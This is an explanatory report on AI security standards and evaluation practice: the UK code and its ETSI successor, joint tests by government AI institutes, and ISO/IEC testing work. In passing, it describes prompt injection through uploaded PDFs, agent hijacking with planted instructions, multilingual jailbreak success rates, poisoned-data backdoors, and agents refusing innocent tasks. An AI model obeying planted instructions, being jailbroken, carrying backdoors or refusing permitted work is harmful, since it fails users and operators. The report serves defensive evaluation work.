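One organisation can have several roles. Suppose a hospital builds a chatbot for booking appointments and pays a software company for access to the underlying language model. The software company is a developer. The hospital is the operator, and it is also a developer because it built a system around the model. If it controls the appointment records, it is a data custodian too. Its patients are end-users, and the other groups have to inform them and help protect them. For example, if the software company finds a security threat that it can't resolve, it has to tell the hospital, and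 the hospital has to tell the patients.

The 13 principles cover five stages in the life of a system and contain 72 provisions. In these provisions, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. Some provisions contain both.

| Stage | Principles | Provisions with a "shall" |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security as well as performance; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility | 18 of 26 |
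| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate | 22 of 31 |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and others affected | 4 of 5 |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates; 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | 3 of 8 |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | 2 of 2 |

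To claim it follows the code, an organisation must meet at least every "shall" requirement that applies to it. All six provisions on the supply chain contain such a requirement, but only two of the six on testing and one of the four on monitoring do.

ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the implementation guide that accompanies the standard, expects organisations to follow the standard's recommendations, which are marked by the word "should", unless they are inappropriate, for example because of the type of model.

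### From national code to European Standard

ETSI's committee on securing AI published the code as a technical specification in April 2025, less than three months after the British government released it. ETSI can issue a technical specification without a vote by national standards bodies, but a European Standard needs one. Hall's *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI* describes how the British government department and its partners prepared for that vote. National bodies collected comments and voted, and British companies could give their views at an online session on 6 November. The British Standards Institution took part although the UK has left the EU.

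The procedure ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) reported that it had gathered views through the national bodies of more than 30 European countries.

ETSI barely changed the British code's requirements. When ETSI (2025) announced the technical specification, it counted 72 "trackable principles", the same number as in the code. The final text, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), has the same 72 provisions with small changes of wording. Most of the new material is about how the text relates to other rules. ETSI explained that developers can be "providers" under the EU AI Act and that operators can be "deployers", or providers if they change the system. It also widened the definition of operators to include organisations that maintain a system, and added a reference to the planned document on assessing conformity.

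The standard retains at least one drafting problem from the code. Both define "affected entities" as people and technologies that AI systems do *not* directly affect. The drafters presumably meant those affected indirectly.

The European standard differs little from the UK code, so companies that already followed the code have little extra work to do. The UK government (2025) promised to update the code to mirror the standard, which should also be easy. But the European stage mainly added formal approval, and it is hard to find any requirement that it improved.

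The code became a standard in ten months, while an ISO standard normally takes three years. ETSI started with a nearly finished text that had already been through a public consultation, an approach that NIST's zero drafts also use. This can be fast when the standards body largely accepts the text, but an ISO committee with members from the United States and China might have wanted more changes.

Approval required national standards bodies to publish or endorse the standard, and to withdraw any conflicting national standard, by 30 September 2026. In Estonia, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) took effect on 31 December 2025, nine months before that deadline.

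### What an organisation would have to show

The standard requires developers to ensure that every model, application and system they release to operators or end-users has been tested as part of a security assessment. Operators must then test the system before they deploy it, with the developers' support. ETSI also recommends that both use independent testers with relevant skills, and that developers share their findings with operators. Developers should check whether a model's answers let people reverse engineer it or gain unintended influence over the system.

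Under ETSI's guide, organisations choose tests based on the threats they have already identified. If patients can upload PDF files to a hospital's chatbot, an attacker could hide instructions in one, so testers should try this. A fraud detection system needs different tests, such as submitting fraudulent transactions designed to look legitimate. For a large language model, the guide suggests red-teaming to find out whether people can get around its restrictions or make it repeat its training data.

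The hospital could show an assessor its list of threats, a test plan and a dated report that identifies the version tested, the attacks tried and the ones that worked. It should also have records of the repairs and any retests. But ETSI sets no minimum number of attacks and no acceptable success rate, so a hospital that tried each attack once could claim to meet the requirement as well as one that tried each 25 times. The American tests of agent hijacking showed how much the number of attempts can matter.

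Provision 5.2.4-2 requires developers who use public training data to document how they obtained it, where it came from and how they use it in the model. They may discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, so they need to be able to trace it. ETSI recommends that they record at least the source, such as the URL of each web page, and the date and time of collection.

Suppose a website's owner discovers that an attacker altered its pages between 3 and 10 March. A developer whose records show that it collected the pages on 1 March can rule out this attack, and one whose records show 5 March knows which data to examine. A third developer has recorded only that it gathered text from public websites in spring. It may not know whether it used this site, yet it could argue that it had met the requirement and left out only the recommended details.

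Good evidence here would be a log of sources and collection times, and a record of which models the developer trained on each dataset. An assessor could pick several training documents at random and ask the developer to trace them.

Provision 5.2.4-1.2, on cryptographic hashes, is the easiest of the three to check. A hash function H turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length. ETSI's guide gives the example of SHA-256, whose values are 256 bits long. Changing a single bit of the file almost certainly changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same SHA-256 hash. The check has three steps:

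1. The developer calculates h = H(m) for the model file m and publishes h.
2. The recipient calculates H(m′) for the file m′ that it received.
3. If H(m′) = h, the recipient has the file that the developer released. If not, it should reject the file.

An attacker who can replace both the file and the published hash can defeat this check, so the guide advises small developers of openly available models to publish the hash in several places. A matching hash also doesn't show that the model is safe, because an attacker may have planted a backdoor during training, before the developer computed the hash.

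To show compliance, a developer can point to the published hashes, and an assessor can download the model and recalculate them. The hospital doesn't have to do this for its chatbot, because it doesn't give anyone else a model file.

### Assessment and use

ETSI left the question of how to verify compliance to a separate document, TS 104 216. *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, a notice from the British technology trade association techUK, reported in January 2026 that this document was still in development. Without agreed criteria, two assessors could read the same test report and disagree about whether it was good enough.

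A government study found that a significant number of firms in the British market already sold services matching parts of the code, and the security testing firm HackerOne has written about the standard. Such services can find weaknesses or produce evidence, but they are not accredited certification, which some respondents to the consultation had asked the government to support.

Hall expected organisations to use the standard in their internal policies, purchasing and audits. In a May 2026 article, ETSI promised businesses lower compliance costs but named no company that followed the standard and gave no figures for savings or prevented attacks. Adoption of the text by standards bodies is therefore easier to show than adoption by companies.

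If the government repeated the 2024 survey, a fall in the share of companies without AI-specific practices, then 47%, would show that companies had changed, though not necessarily because of the code. They might also have reacted to news of attacks or to customers' demands. Asking them which documents they followed would help separate these causes. techUK's *Call for views on the Cyber Security of AI* (2024) asked how the government would monitor uptake and judge whether the code worked. The government's response concentrated on promoting the code and developing the standard.

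### Why the standard gives no presumption under the AI Act

A "European Standard" is a text that a European standards organisation has approved through the required procedure. For it to become a harmonised standard, which carries a legal presumption of compliance with the parts of a law it covers, the European Commission must also have requested it to support that law, and the EU's Official Journal must cite it.

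EN 304 223 grew out of a British government initiative, and the Estonian catalogue lists no directive or regulation that the standard supports. CEN and CENELEC are responsible for the standards meant to give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. ETSI reported that experts from both bodies contributed to EN 304 223, and it has produced a document matching the standard's requirements to the Act. That document can help a company find relevant measures, and the company's test reports may help persuade a regulator. The company would still have to show that those measures satisfy the law.

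The standard can therefore bring "alignment with European legislation", as ETSI claims, without having any special legal effect. Its content might also need to change before the Commission could cite it. EN 304 223 lets operators choose controls partly by cost and by their own tolerance for risk. This is normal in corporate security, where the company bears much of the loss. It is less suitable for a law that protects other people, since a hospital might tolerate a risk that its patients would not.

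### Objections and replies

Most of the members who contributed to techUK's response saw no need for a new national code. They wanted the government to apply existing standards to AI first and add to them where necessary, which is roughly what NIST is doing with its control overlays. The 80% support the government reported is a poor measure of industry opinion because the consultation counted responses, and an association representing more than 1,000 companies could submit only one.

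The members also thought the draft was too immature for an international standard and lacked practical advice. The implementation guide provides much of that advice, but the requirements themselves are still general. For example, developers have to apply "proportionate protections" to confidential models and provide security updates "where possible". The government replied that it didn't want the code to be prescriptive. That is reasonable for a text that has to cover both a shop's chatbot and a new language model, but it makes the missing assessment criteria more important.

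Small firms have a better case for complaint, because a shop that rents its chatbot can skip the provisions on hashes but still needs staff training, an inventory, a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, tests, and plans for incidents and recovery. The British government also expected organisations to follow its separate codes on software and cyber governance. When it asked about costs, 62% of the 65 organisations that answered expected financial or other effects, but very few supplied data. The government said it believed a successful attack would cost more than good security, but it gave no figures. The comparison also depends on how likely an attack is and how much the measures reduce that likelihood.

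One techUK member doubted that the United States or China would accept a standard from a European organisation. The government preferred ETSI because industry has a key role there, its standards are free and its process is usually fast, as it was in this case. Acceptance outside Europe is less certain, although ETSI has tried to make this easier by matching the requirements to NIST's Cyber AI Profile and Singapore's security guidelines.

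Another limitation is that the standard contains almost nothing on testing a model's dangerous abilities. A developer could meet every requirement with a model that is excellent at breaking into hospital networks, as long as the model itself was properly protected. The government left this out deliberately. It rejected requests to add safety, bias and ethics to the code, pointing out that UK AISI already tested advanced models for serious risks, and promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models.

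ETSI likewise treats misuse as outside the scope of its guide, but notes that some security measures also make misuse harder. For example, limiting how many requests a user can send slows down both someone trying to copy a model and someone using it to attack others. In January 2026, ETSI announced a further report applying the standard's principles to generative AI, whose subjects include deepfakes and disinformation.

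## Joint tests by the international network of government AI institutes

The British and American institutes belong to a network of government bodies that study how to test AI. In three joint exercises, published between November 2024 and July 2025, members ran tests, compared their results and tried to explain the differences. The network has since published voluntary guidance based partly on that experience.

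### Members and the change of name

The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, according to NIST. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The EU's representative, the AI Office, also enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models.

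At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, members of the group that began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. By then the American and British institutes had dropped "safety" from their names. The joint exercises had focused on methods from the start, so the new name also fits them.

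| Published | Who ran the models | Models | Languages | Tasks | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | English, plus one test in 14 languages | School maths, reading, general knowledge | Comparison with known answers |
| February 2025 | Singapore, with repeats by Japan and Australia; UK for cybersecurity | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Ten | Harmful requests, cybersecurity tasks | For harmful requests, an AI judge and human annotators |
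| July 2025 | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea; UK, EU and Australia for cybersecurity | Four main models, all unnamed | Nine for fraud and data leaks | Fraud, data leaks, hacking puzzles | Two AI judges and human annotators; exact answers for the puzzles |

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, November 2026) found no later published exercise by the network. The British and American institutes have continued to test models together, but as bilateral projects.

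### How one maths test produced different scores

The American, British and Singaporean institutes used the first trial to compare methods. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on three benchmarks, and their experts met every week to discuss the settings and results. Two of the benchmarks were probably already too easy for the best models, but that didn't matter much for comparing methods.

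One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of school maths word problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. But Singapore's first score was 89.9%, compared with 96.4% for the US and 94.8% for the UK.

The institutes looked for the cause by sharing their code and output logs and reading the model's answers together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the cause as differences in how the software extracted the final answer and how much text the model could write.

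These settings can cause a model to fail a problem it could solve. In a made-up example, a shop has 14 boxes of six eggs, nine eggs are broken, and the model must work out how many are unbroken. It calculates that there are 84 eggs and starts to subtract the nine. If it reaches its text limit before it finishes, a program that takes the last complete calculation as the answer will record 84 instead of 75.

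After the institutes aligned their methods, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems, so the correction was worth about 83 of them:

(0.962 − 0.899) × 1,319 ≈ 83.

The apparent error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%. The American and British margins of error were 0.5 and 0.6 points, each less than a tenth of the correction. Such margins cover chance variation and do not show whether the software is reading answers wrongly.

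The British score remained 1.6 points below the American one, a difference of about 21 problems. Both institutes used the same problems, so neither got an easier set by luck, and some difference in method probably remained, perhaps the choice of worked examples. If the results had come from separate random sets of problems, the standard error of the gap would have been √(0.5² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.8 points. The gap would then have been about two standard errors, near the limit of what chance could plausibly explain.

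A second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, tests whether a model can answer questions about a passage and recognise when the passage contains no answer. The institutes deliberately wrote different prompts for it:

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | None | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 |

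The F1 score gives partial credit. It combines precision (P), the share of the response that is correct, with recall (R), the share of the correct answer that the response includes:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If the right answer is "River Thames" and the model writes "Thames", then P is 1, R is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.67.

The American team's score was 9.4 points higher than the British team's, after the Americans had spent extra time improving their prompt. Because they changed both the reasoning and the instructions, the results don't show how much each change contributed. Neither team had a bug to fix. The British score is a better guide to what someone gets from a simple request, and the American score is a better guide to what the model can do with help. Singapore's original maths score was not useful for either purpose.

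### Ten languages and an automated judge

Only the US ran the first trial's multilingual benchmark. Llama did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili, but the worked examples were all in English, which may have widened the gap. For the February 2025 exercise, the network used native speakers from its members.

Members translated up to 699 prompts into nine languages for a joint test, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). The full set covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore ran the prompts on Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Another language model labelled whether each response was acceptable and whether it was a refusal, and people then checked the labels.

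Human annotators judged one model's answers acceptable 85.1% of the time on average, and the other's 73.7%. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and they were weakest against jailbreaks. In Japan's analysis, jailbreaks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

The automated judge disagreed with people most often in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). The Japanese team published enough detail to show how this affects a safety score. These are its results for 400 prompts from one of the datasets:

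| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge found unacceptable | 41 | 11 |
| Answers people found unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| Acceptability according to the judge | 89.8% | 97.3% |
| Acceptability according to people | 79.8% | 92.5% |

The judge rated both models as safer than people did, and it put them closer together, with a gap of 7.5 points instead of almost 13. The Japanese team considered it promising as a screening tool because people agreed with every "unacceptable" verdict it gave, but that seems too generous. A safety screen should miss as few bad answers as possible, even if it raises some false alarms, and this one missed 40 of Model 1's 81. To find them, somebody would have to read the 359 answers that the judge had passed.

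The true disagreement may have been larger, because the Japanese annotators could see the judge's verdicts while they worked. In the next exercise, the network kept those verdicts on a separate sheet.

Many of the judge's mistakes came from accepting answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful advice. Other mistakes depended on the language. In Farsi, the judge often overlooked a refusal unless it came at the start of the response, although Farsi speakers may consider it rude to open with one. In French, the judge agreed with people about acceptability 97% of the time.

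Translation raised problems that a better judge wouldn't solve. One prompt treated copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as an offence, but Canada's Cantonese annotator pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. Some models also didn't answer in the language of the test. In the Cantonese test, one replied entirely in English half the time and entirely in Mandarin 42% of the time. Its score therefore measures how safely it responds to Cantonese requests, but provides very little evidence about the safety of what it writes in Cantonese.

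A model can even pass a test because it misunderstands the question. In a French-language test, one model was supposed to avoid discussing space travel but agreed to decode a hidden question about the first crewed Moon landing. It passed because it wrongly decoded the question as one about the world's largest country.

The exercise also had a cybersecurity part, in which the UK ran 40 hacking tasks and a French benchmark of 13,000 prompts on Mistral Large, ten times each. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gives no scores for these but reports that the results were quicker to review than in November because members had agreed on prompts and software beforehand.

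### Testing agents on fraud and data leaks

The network published its third exercise to accompany a July 2025 meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The United States was the only member that did not take part, possibly because the Department of Commerce had reorganised the American institute a month earlier.

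Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks per language, which two agents attempted with simulated tools such as email and banking software. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were innocent requests that either exposed the agent to planted instructions or were vague enough that a careless agent could send data to the wrong person. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, including some on phishing and impersonation.

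The larger agent passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. Both figures are much lower than those for chatbots in February. An agent failed if it did something harmful, but also if it refused an innocent task or couldn't use its tools well enough to finish certain ones. In English, about 30% of innocent tasks ended in an execution failure. Separate rates for harmful behavior and execution failures would be more useful to a buyer, who would deal with the two problems differently.

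Translation affected these tests more than the chatbot tests because the tools were computer code. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, the tool might fail, which could lower the agent's score for a reason unrelated to safety. Members translated about 1,000 tools and couldn't test every translated function.

Depending on the language, one automated judge disagreed with people in 15–36% of cases and the other in 23–41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually more lenient than people, but both were stricter in Mandarin, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score wouldn't correct the results.

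With 156 tasks, a pass rate near 46% has a standard error of about 4 points, and a 2-point gap between languages is only three tasks. So Seah and colleagues were right to give more weight to patterns of behaviour than to exact rankings.

### When changing the settings made little difference

For the cybersecurity part, the UK, the EU and Australia tested two open models on 40 professional-level hacking puzzles from Cybench and 79 generally easier ones from Intercode. They made ten attempts at each puzzle and changed one setting at a time.

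Most of the changes made little difference to success. In one set of runs, the models solved 67.5% and 56.5% of the Intercode puzzles but only 10.5% and 8.2% of the Cybench ones, so the choice of benchmark mattered far more than the wording of the prompt. Raising the "temperature", a setting that makes output more random, hurt one model's performance but not the other's. The first model used up its text budget in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the budget hardly helped because the model was mostly repeating itself.

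This is consistent with the 2024 trial, in which small differences had a large effect. The GSM8K scores in that trial differed partly because the scoring programs had to find the answer in a longer piece of text, whereas a hacking puzzle ends when the agent submits a secret string of characters, which a program can easily check. The settings that hardly affected the hacking scores could still affect how much text a model used. Without the tool for running Python programs, one model used 120 times as much text on Intercode because it had to work around the missing tool.

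The logs also showed faults in the test itself. The instructions for one puzzle named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was actually called "encrypt.py", and Seah and colleagues attributed four failures in ten attempts to this error. Those failures account for only about half a percentage point of the overall Intercode score (4 out of 790), but they badly distorted that puzzle's result. If every country had used the same faulty puzzle, all would have had the same error, so a test can give repeatable results across laboratories and still be incorrect.

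### Inspect and the value of shared code

The exercises used two free, open-source programs. Singapore's Moonshot ran the multilingual tests and those on fraud and leaks, and UK AISI's Inspect ran the cybersecurity tests. In Inspect, an evaluation has a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that puts each task to the model and a "scorer" that marks the result. Evaluators can change one part without changing the others. Inspect also runs agents, handles errors and records each run in a standard log that other institutes can open and search.

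A written protocol might specify eight worked examples, step-by-step reasoning and a comparison of the final answer with the key. All three institutes could have followed it on GSM8K and still got different scores, because it doesn't specify how to identify the final answer, whether "$1,200" equals "1200" or what to do with an unfinished response. Whoever writes the evaluation code decides each of these, even if they don't notice they are making a choice.

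Sharing code also lets countries use each other's work without meeting. The July 2025 exercise used the US institute's published version of Cybench and its agents, although the US didn't take part.

Evaluators who run the same code can still get different results. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) warns that companies hosting the same model may compress it differently or limit how much text it can read. Answers can vary even at a temperature of zero because of how a host groups requests. The network therefore advises evaluators to record the host, the model version and the exact version of the code, and to keep full logs of the model's work and the judge's decisions. People must also decide whether a long description of a crime amounts to help. French and English annotators gave different verdicts on similar answers about disabling copyright protection.

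### The practices all members accept

In February 2026 the network published eight practices as areas of consensus among its members. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists them:

- Decide what the evaluation is for before designing or running it.
- Explain the methods and choices so that others can, in principle, repeat the work.
- Decide whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in expected use, and choose the settings accordingly.
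- Check quality during design and again when the results arrive, for example by reading transcripts.
- Describe each evaluation separately, including any efforts to improve the model's performance.
- Make the main findings understandable to non-specialists.
- Report uncertainty, and make test conditions realistic enough for the results to apply elsewhere.
- Consider different languages and cultures.

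The network also listed five open questions. Should every evaluation start from a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm? What should evaluators do first when money and time are short? Which details should they keep secret? How flexible should report templates be? How should evaluators test whole AI systems instead of just models?

Two of these questions show that the consensus is narrower than it appears. All members want results that others can reproduce, but they haven't settled how much information to release when it could help an attacker. They also agree that report templates are useful, but haven't agreed on how much a template should prescribe. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the American institute called the consensus "preliminary".

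Some members have since given their own answers to the open questions. Canada favours as much openness as possible, except for details such as dangerous biological data or working jailbreaks. France advises evaluators with few resources to ask which result would change a decision, and to start with quick tests. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presents these answers as papers by individual members, so they aren't yet network policy.

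The network completed its first full guidance document in July 2026. The document draws heavily on NIST's draft on benchmarks and covers only existing automated tests, leaving out red-teaming, uplift studies and most of the problems specific to agents. Under one of its rules, evaluators comparing models should always mark answers in the same way, but may adapt the prompts to each model to measure its best performance. Consistent marking would have removed one cause of the maths discrepancy in the 2024 results, the different methods of extracting answers, but not the other, the different text limits. Because evaluators may adapt prompts, all three reading scores in those results could be legitimate.

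The network also recommends that evaluators adjust their prompts on one set of tasks and report results from another, so that they don't tune the prompts to the final test. It suggests reserving 20–30% of the tasks for the final test, but calls this a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of tasks matters more. Cybench has 40 puzzles, so this would leave 8 to 12 for the final test. With ten puzzles, one extra success raises the score by 10 percentage points. Evaluators with a small benchmark may need to find more tasks before they can follow the advice.

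### Evidence for a standard

The exercises did not produce a standard. The network is not a recognised standards body and has no formal approval procedure. Nobody can certify an evaluator against its guidance, and the eight practices are too general for an assessor to check. For example, "report uncertainty" could mean giving a margin of error for each score or adding a sentence that says the sample was small.

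The exercises provide evidence that a standards committee would otherwise have to collect. The GSM8K result is a good reason to require evaluators to publish how they extract answers. The Japanese results support checking automated judges against human judgments in every language. On the cybersecurity tests, uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. This is useful when choosing a minimum number of attempts, but two models and two benchmarks are too few to set a minimum for every test.

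Adan and colleagues raise a different concern, about who controls the methods. In each exercise, the leading institutes also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya translated, annotated and eventually wrote its own tasks, but there is no record of it running a model in any exercise. Its fraud tasks therefore depended on other countries' judges, which were among the least reliable in Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues recommend giving participants direct access to models and letting each lead part of the work.

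The records don't show whether Kenya wanted a larger role and couldn't get one. Canada, a much richer country, didn't run any models either. Dividing the work also saves money, and open-source tools let any member with the necessary computers repeat much of it later. But the concern is reasonable if the results are to support an international standard, because a country that has only marked answers has had less chance to find faults in the software that produced them.

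Members also want different things from the network. NIST said the American institute took part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and would keep advocating for US interests. UK AISI emphasises trust and AI adoption. The EU's AI Office must enforce a law, so a test result that leads to a voluntary fix in the United States could become evidence in a European enforcement case.

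These differences probably make it easier to agree on methods than on what to do about the results. The exercises used mainly public benchmarks, and the network said the February 2025 results shouldn't be read as a judgment on whether any model was safe or fit for release. The practices don't set an acceptable failure rate or list the abilities that should delay a release. An American official and a European regulator can both accept a rule about reporting uncertainty, even if they would disagree about whether a model that fails 20% of a safety test should be on sale.

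## The ISO/IEC testing standards and the national guides of Singapore, Japan and China

The joint tests showed how much a model's score can depend on small choices of method, but the institutes that ran them cannot approve standards. ISO and IEC can, and in 2025 their joint committee on AI, SC 42, took on projects for red-teaming and for testing generative AI. Both were still in development in early December 2026.

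Several governments have written their own guides. Singapore's and Japan's are voluntary. China's security requirements for generative AI are also formally voluntary, but Chinese regulators expect companies to meet them before releasing a chatbot to the public.

### How countries take part in SC 42

Each country joins SC 42 through one national body, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the British Standards Institution (BSI) or Enterprise Singapore. This body nominates experts to the working groups that write the texts and casts the country's single vote. ISO (2025) also lists ANSI as the committee's secretariat, which organises its work.

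The public can reach the committee only through these bodies. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* describes the proposal for testing generative AI and includes a comment form. A British engineer who thinks the proposal is too narrow can tell BSI, which then decides whether to include her point in the UK's position. People in countries without an active national committee have no comparable route.

SC 42 shares its working group on testing with SC 7, the ISO/IEC committee on software engineering. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, the parent committee for information technology, SC 42 has also set up groups to coordinate with the committee on information security and with the European committee on AI. This coordination takes time, but it makes the committees less likely to define the same term differently.

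### The 42119 series

The ISO/IEC 42119 series is SC 42's main work on testing. Its parts are Technical Specifications, which need less agreement than a full International Standard and suit subjects that are still changing.

| Part | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| TS 42119-2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published in November 2025 |
| TS 42119-3 | Verification and validation | Second version of the final draft, 2026 |
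| TS 42119-7 | Red-teaming | Registered on 15 April 2025; no publication date announced |
| TS 42119-8 | Assessing generative AI systems that take in and produce text | Begun on 12 September 2025; a working group has prepared a draft; no publication date announced |

Part 2 applies ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, an older series of software testing standards, to AI. ISO (2025) describes the approach as risk-based, meaning that testers identify what could go wrong with a system and its development, and choose their methods accordingly.

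Software testers often know the right answer in advance. For a payroll program, they can work out an employee's tax by hand and compare. Nobody can do this for everything a chatbot might write, but some established techniques need no answer key. In metamorphic testing, the tester changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect. If a loan system rejects an applicant, then accepts the same applicant when the tester writes the income as "£40,000" instead of "40000 pounds", one of the two decisions must be wrong, even if the tester doesn't know which.

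According to ISO (2026), Part 3 covers checking a system by formal methods, simulation and evaluation. Formal methods use mathematical proof. An engineer might prove that a warehouse robot's control program never exceeds a certain speed, simulate thousands of crowded aisles to see whether the robot avoids people, and then measure the robot's performance in a real warehouse. The proof is the strongest evidence but covers only the property the engineer wrote down.

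The red-teaming project, Part 7, has the widest scope. ISO/IEC intend it for all types of AI systems, from chatbots to medical scanners. It will cover terminology, how to choose objectives and attack methods, how to plan and run an exercise, and how to report findings. However, its stated scope is only to provide "guidance". If the final text contains no requirements, a company could say it had used Part 7, but an assessor would have no criteria for checking the claim.

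Singapore proposed Part 8, which covers benchmarks and red-teaming and will contain requirements as well as guidance. IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) called it the first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI. The proposal cites the first two joint tests by the government institutes and Japan's red-teaming guide as examples of current practice.

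Red-teaming in Part 8 means attacking a system through prompts. The proposal leaves out data poisoning and model inversion, in which an attacker uses a model's answers to reconstruct its training data. The stated reason is that governments and industry mostly red-team by prompting. That is a practical choice, but a system could do well on every test in Part 8 and still contain a backdoor from poisoned training data. Part 8 also excludes systems that work with images or carry out tasks with other software.

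The proposal rules out setting technical quantities such as a minimum number of prompts. This makes it easier to apply the same text to a bookshop's chatbot and a hospital's, but it sits awkwardly with Singapore's promise of more comparable results. Suppose a system gives a harmful answer to 1% of test prompts. A tester who tries 50 prompts has about a 60% chance of seeing no harmful answers at all:

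0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605.

A tester who tries 5,000 would expect to see about 50. Both testers could follow the same method and reach opposite conclusions. The committee could avoid this without setting a minimum number of prompts by requiring testers to report how many they used and a margin of error.

ISO's 36-month limit, counted from the project's start date in ISO's records, would expire in September 2028. MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks and takes part in SC 42, reports that two parts of the series refer to its benchmarks. Such a reference helps testers find a documented test, but it also gives one producer an advantage over its rivals. It can also go out of date, because the benchmark may lose its value if developers train their models on similar questions before the committee revises the text.

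### What a 42001 certificate shows

Auditors can already certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard published in December 2023, without testing a model. In Singapore, EnterpriseSG leads a national programme to adopt the standard and accredit the certifiers.

An organisation first decides which of its activities the certificate will cover. It assesses the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people, then compares its safeguards with a list of 38 controls. It can leave controls out, but it must explain why. Certificates usually last three years, with yearly checks.

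Under one control in ISO/IEC 42001, a company defines and documents how it verifies and validates its AI systems. An auditor can check that the company has written down its criteria and that staff apply them, but the company chooses the criteria. If it decides that a chatbot is ready after answering 40 of 50 questions correctly, the auditor may question whether that fits the company's own risk assessment, but the standard sets no pass mark.

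A certificate is therefore much better evidence of orderly management than of the chatbot's accuracy. A buyer should also check that the certificate covers the product it is buying, since a company can certify its customer service systems and leave out its hiring software. If SC 42 finishes Part 8, a contract could require both a 42001 certificate and a test that follows Part 8.

ISO/IEC 27090 covers attacks on AI systems, including some that Part 8 leaves out, such as data poisoning. It describes threats throughout a system's life and ways to detect and reduce them. SC 27, the information security committee, is responsible for the document and circulated an enquiry draft in 2025. Like the planned red-teaming text, it is guidance, so an organisation can use it to choose defences but can't be certified against it.

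### NIST's zero drafts

SC 42 may also receive text from NIST's zero drafts. To prepare one, NIST's staff gather views from companies, researchers and others, and publish an outline for comment. They then write a full draft, take comments again and submit the result to a standards organisation.

The testing draft, still an outline at the end of July 2026, covers both a system's design requirements and its intended use. A system can satisfy one and fail the other. For example, a translation program might meet its requirement of 95% accuracy on news articles and still be unfit for translating medicine labels, where one wrong number could kill someone.

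The draft on documenting models and datasets was further along and had a full public version. Good documentation makes tests easier to interpret. For example, if a developer records the sources and collection dates of its training data, a tester can judge whether the model may already have seen a benchmark's answers.

NIST says it will submit zero drafts to the "private sector-led standardization process", a phrase that does not specify which organisation will receive them. SC 42 is an obvious candidate. The testing draft would overlap with existing standards there, because Part 2 of the 42119 series already covers testing and Part 3 covers verification and validation. Other countries would therefore want to know what the draft added. The United States could propose it as a new part, offer sections of it for later editions of the existing parts, or take it to another body.

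A zero draft also gives its writer some influence over the debate. Committee members who receive 40 finished pages tend to discuss the wording and may never ask whether a different approach would be better. Anyone who wants to change the basic design should therefore comment while the text is still an outline.

### Guides from Singapore and Japan

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) had been developing testing tools for several years before Singapore proposed Part 8. AI Verify, which IMDA launched in 2022, combines questions about a company's procedures with technical tests of fairness, explainability and robustness. It was designed mainly for predictive systems, such as those that assess loan applications. Companies use it voluntarily, and it produces a report without a pass mark.

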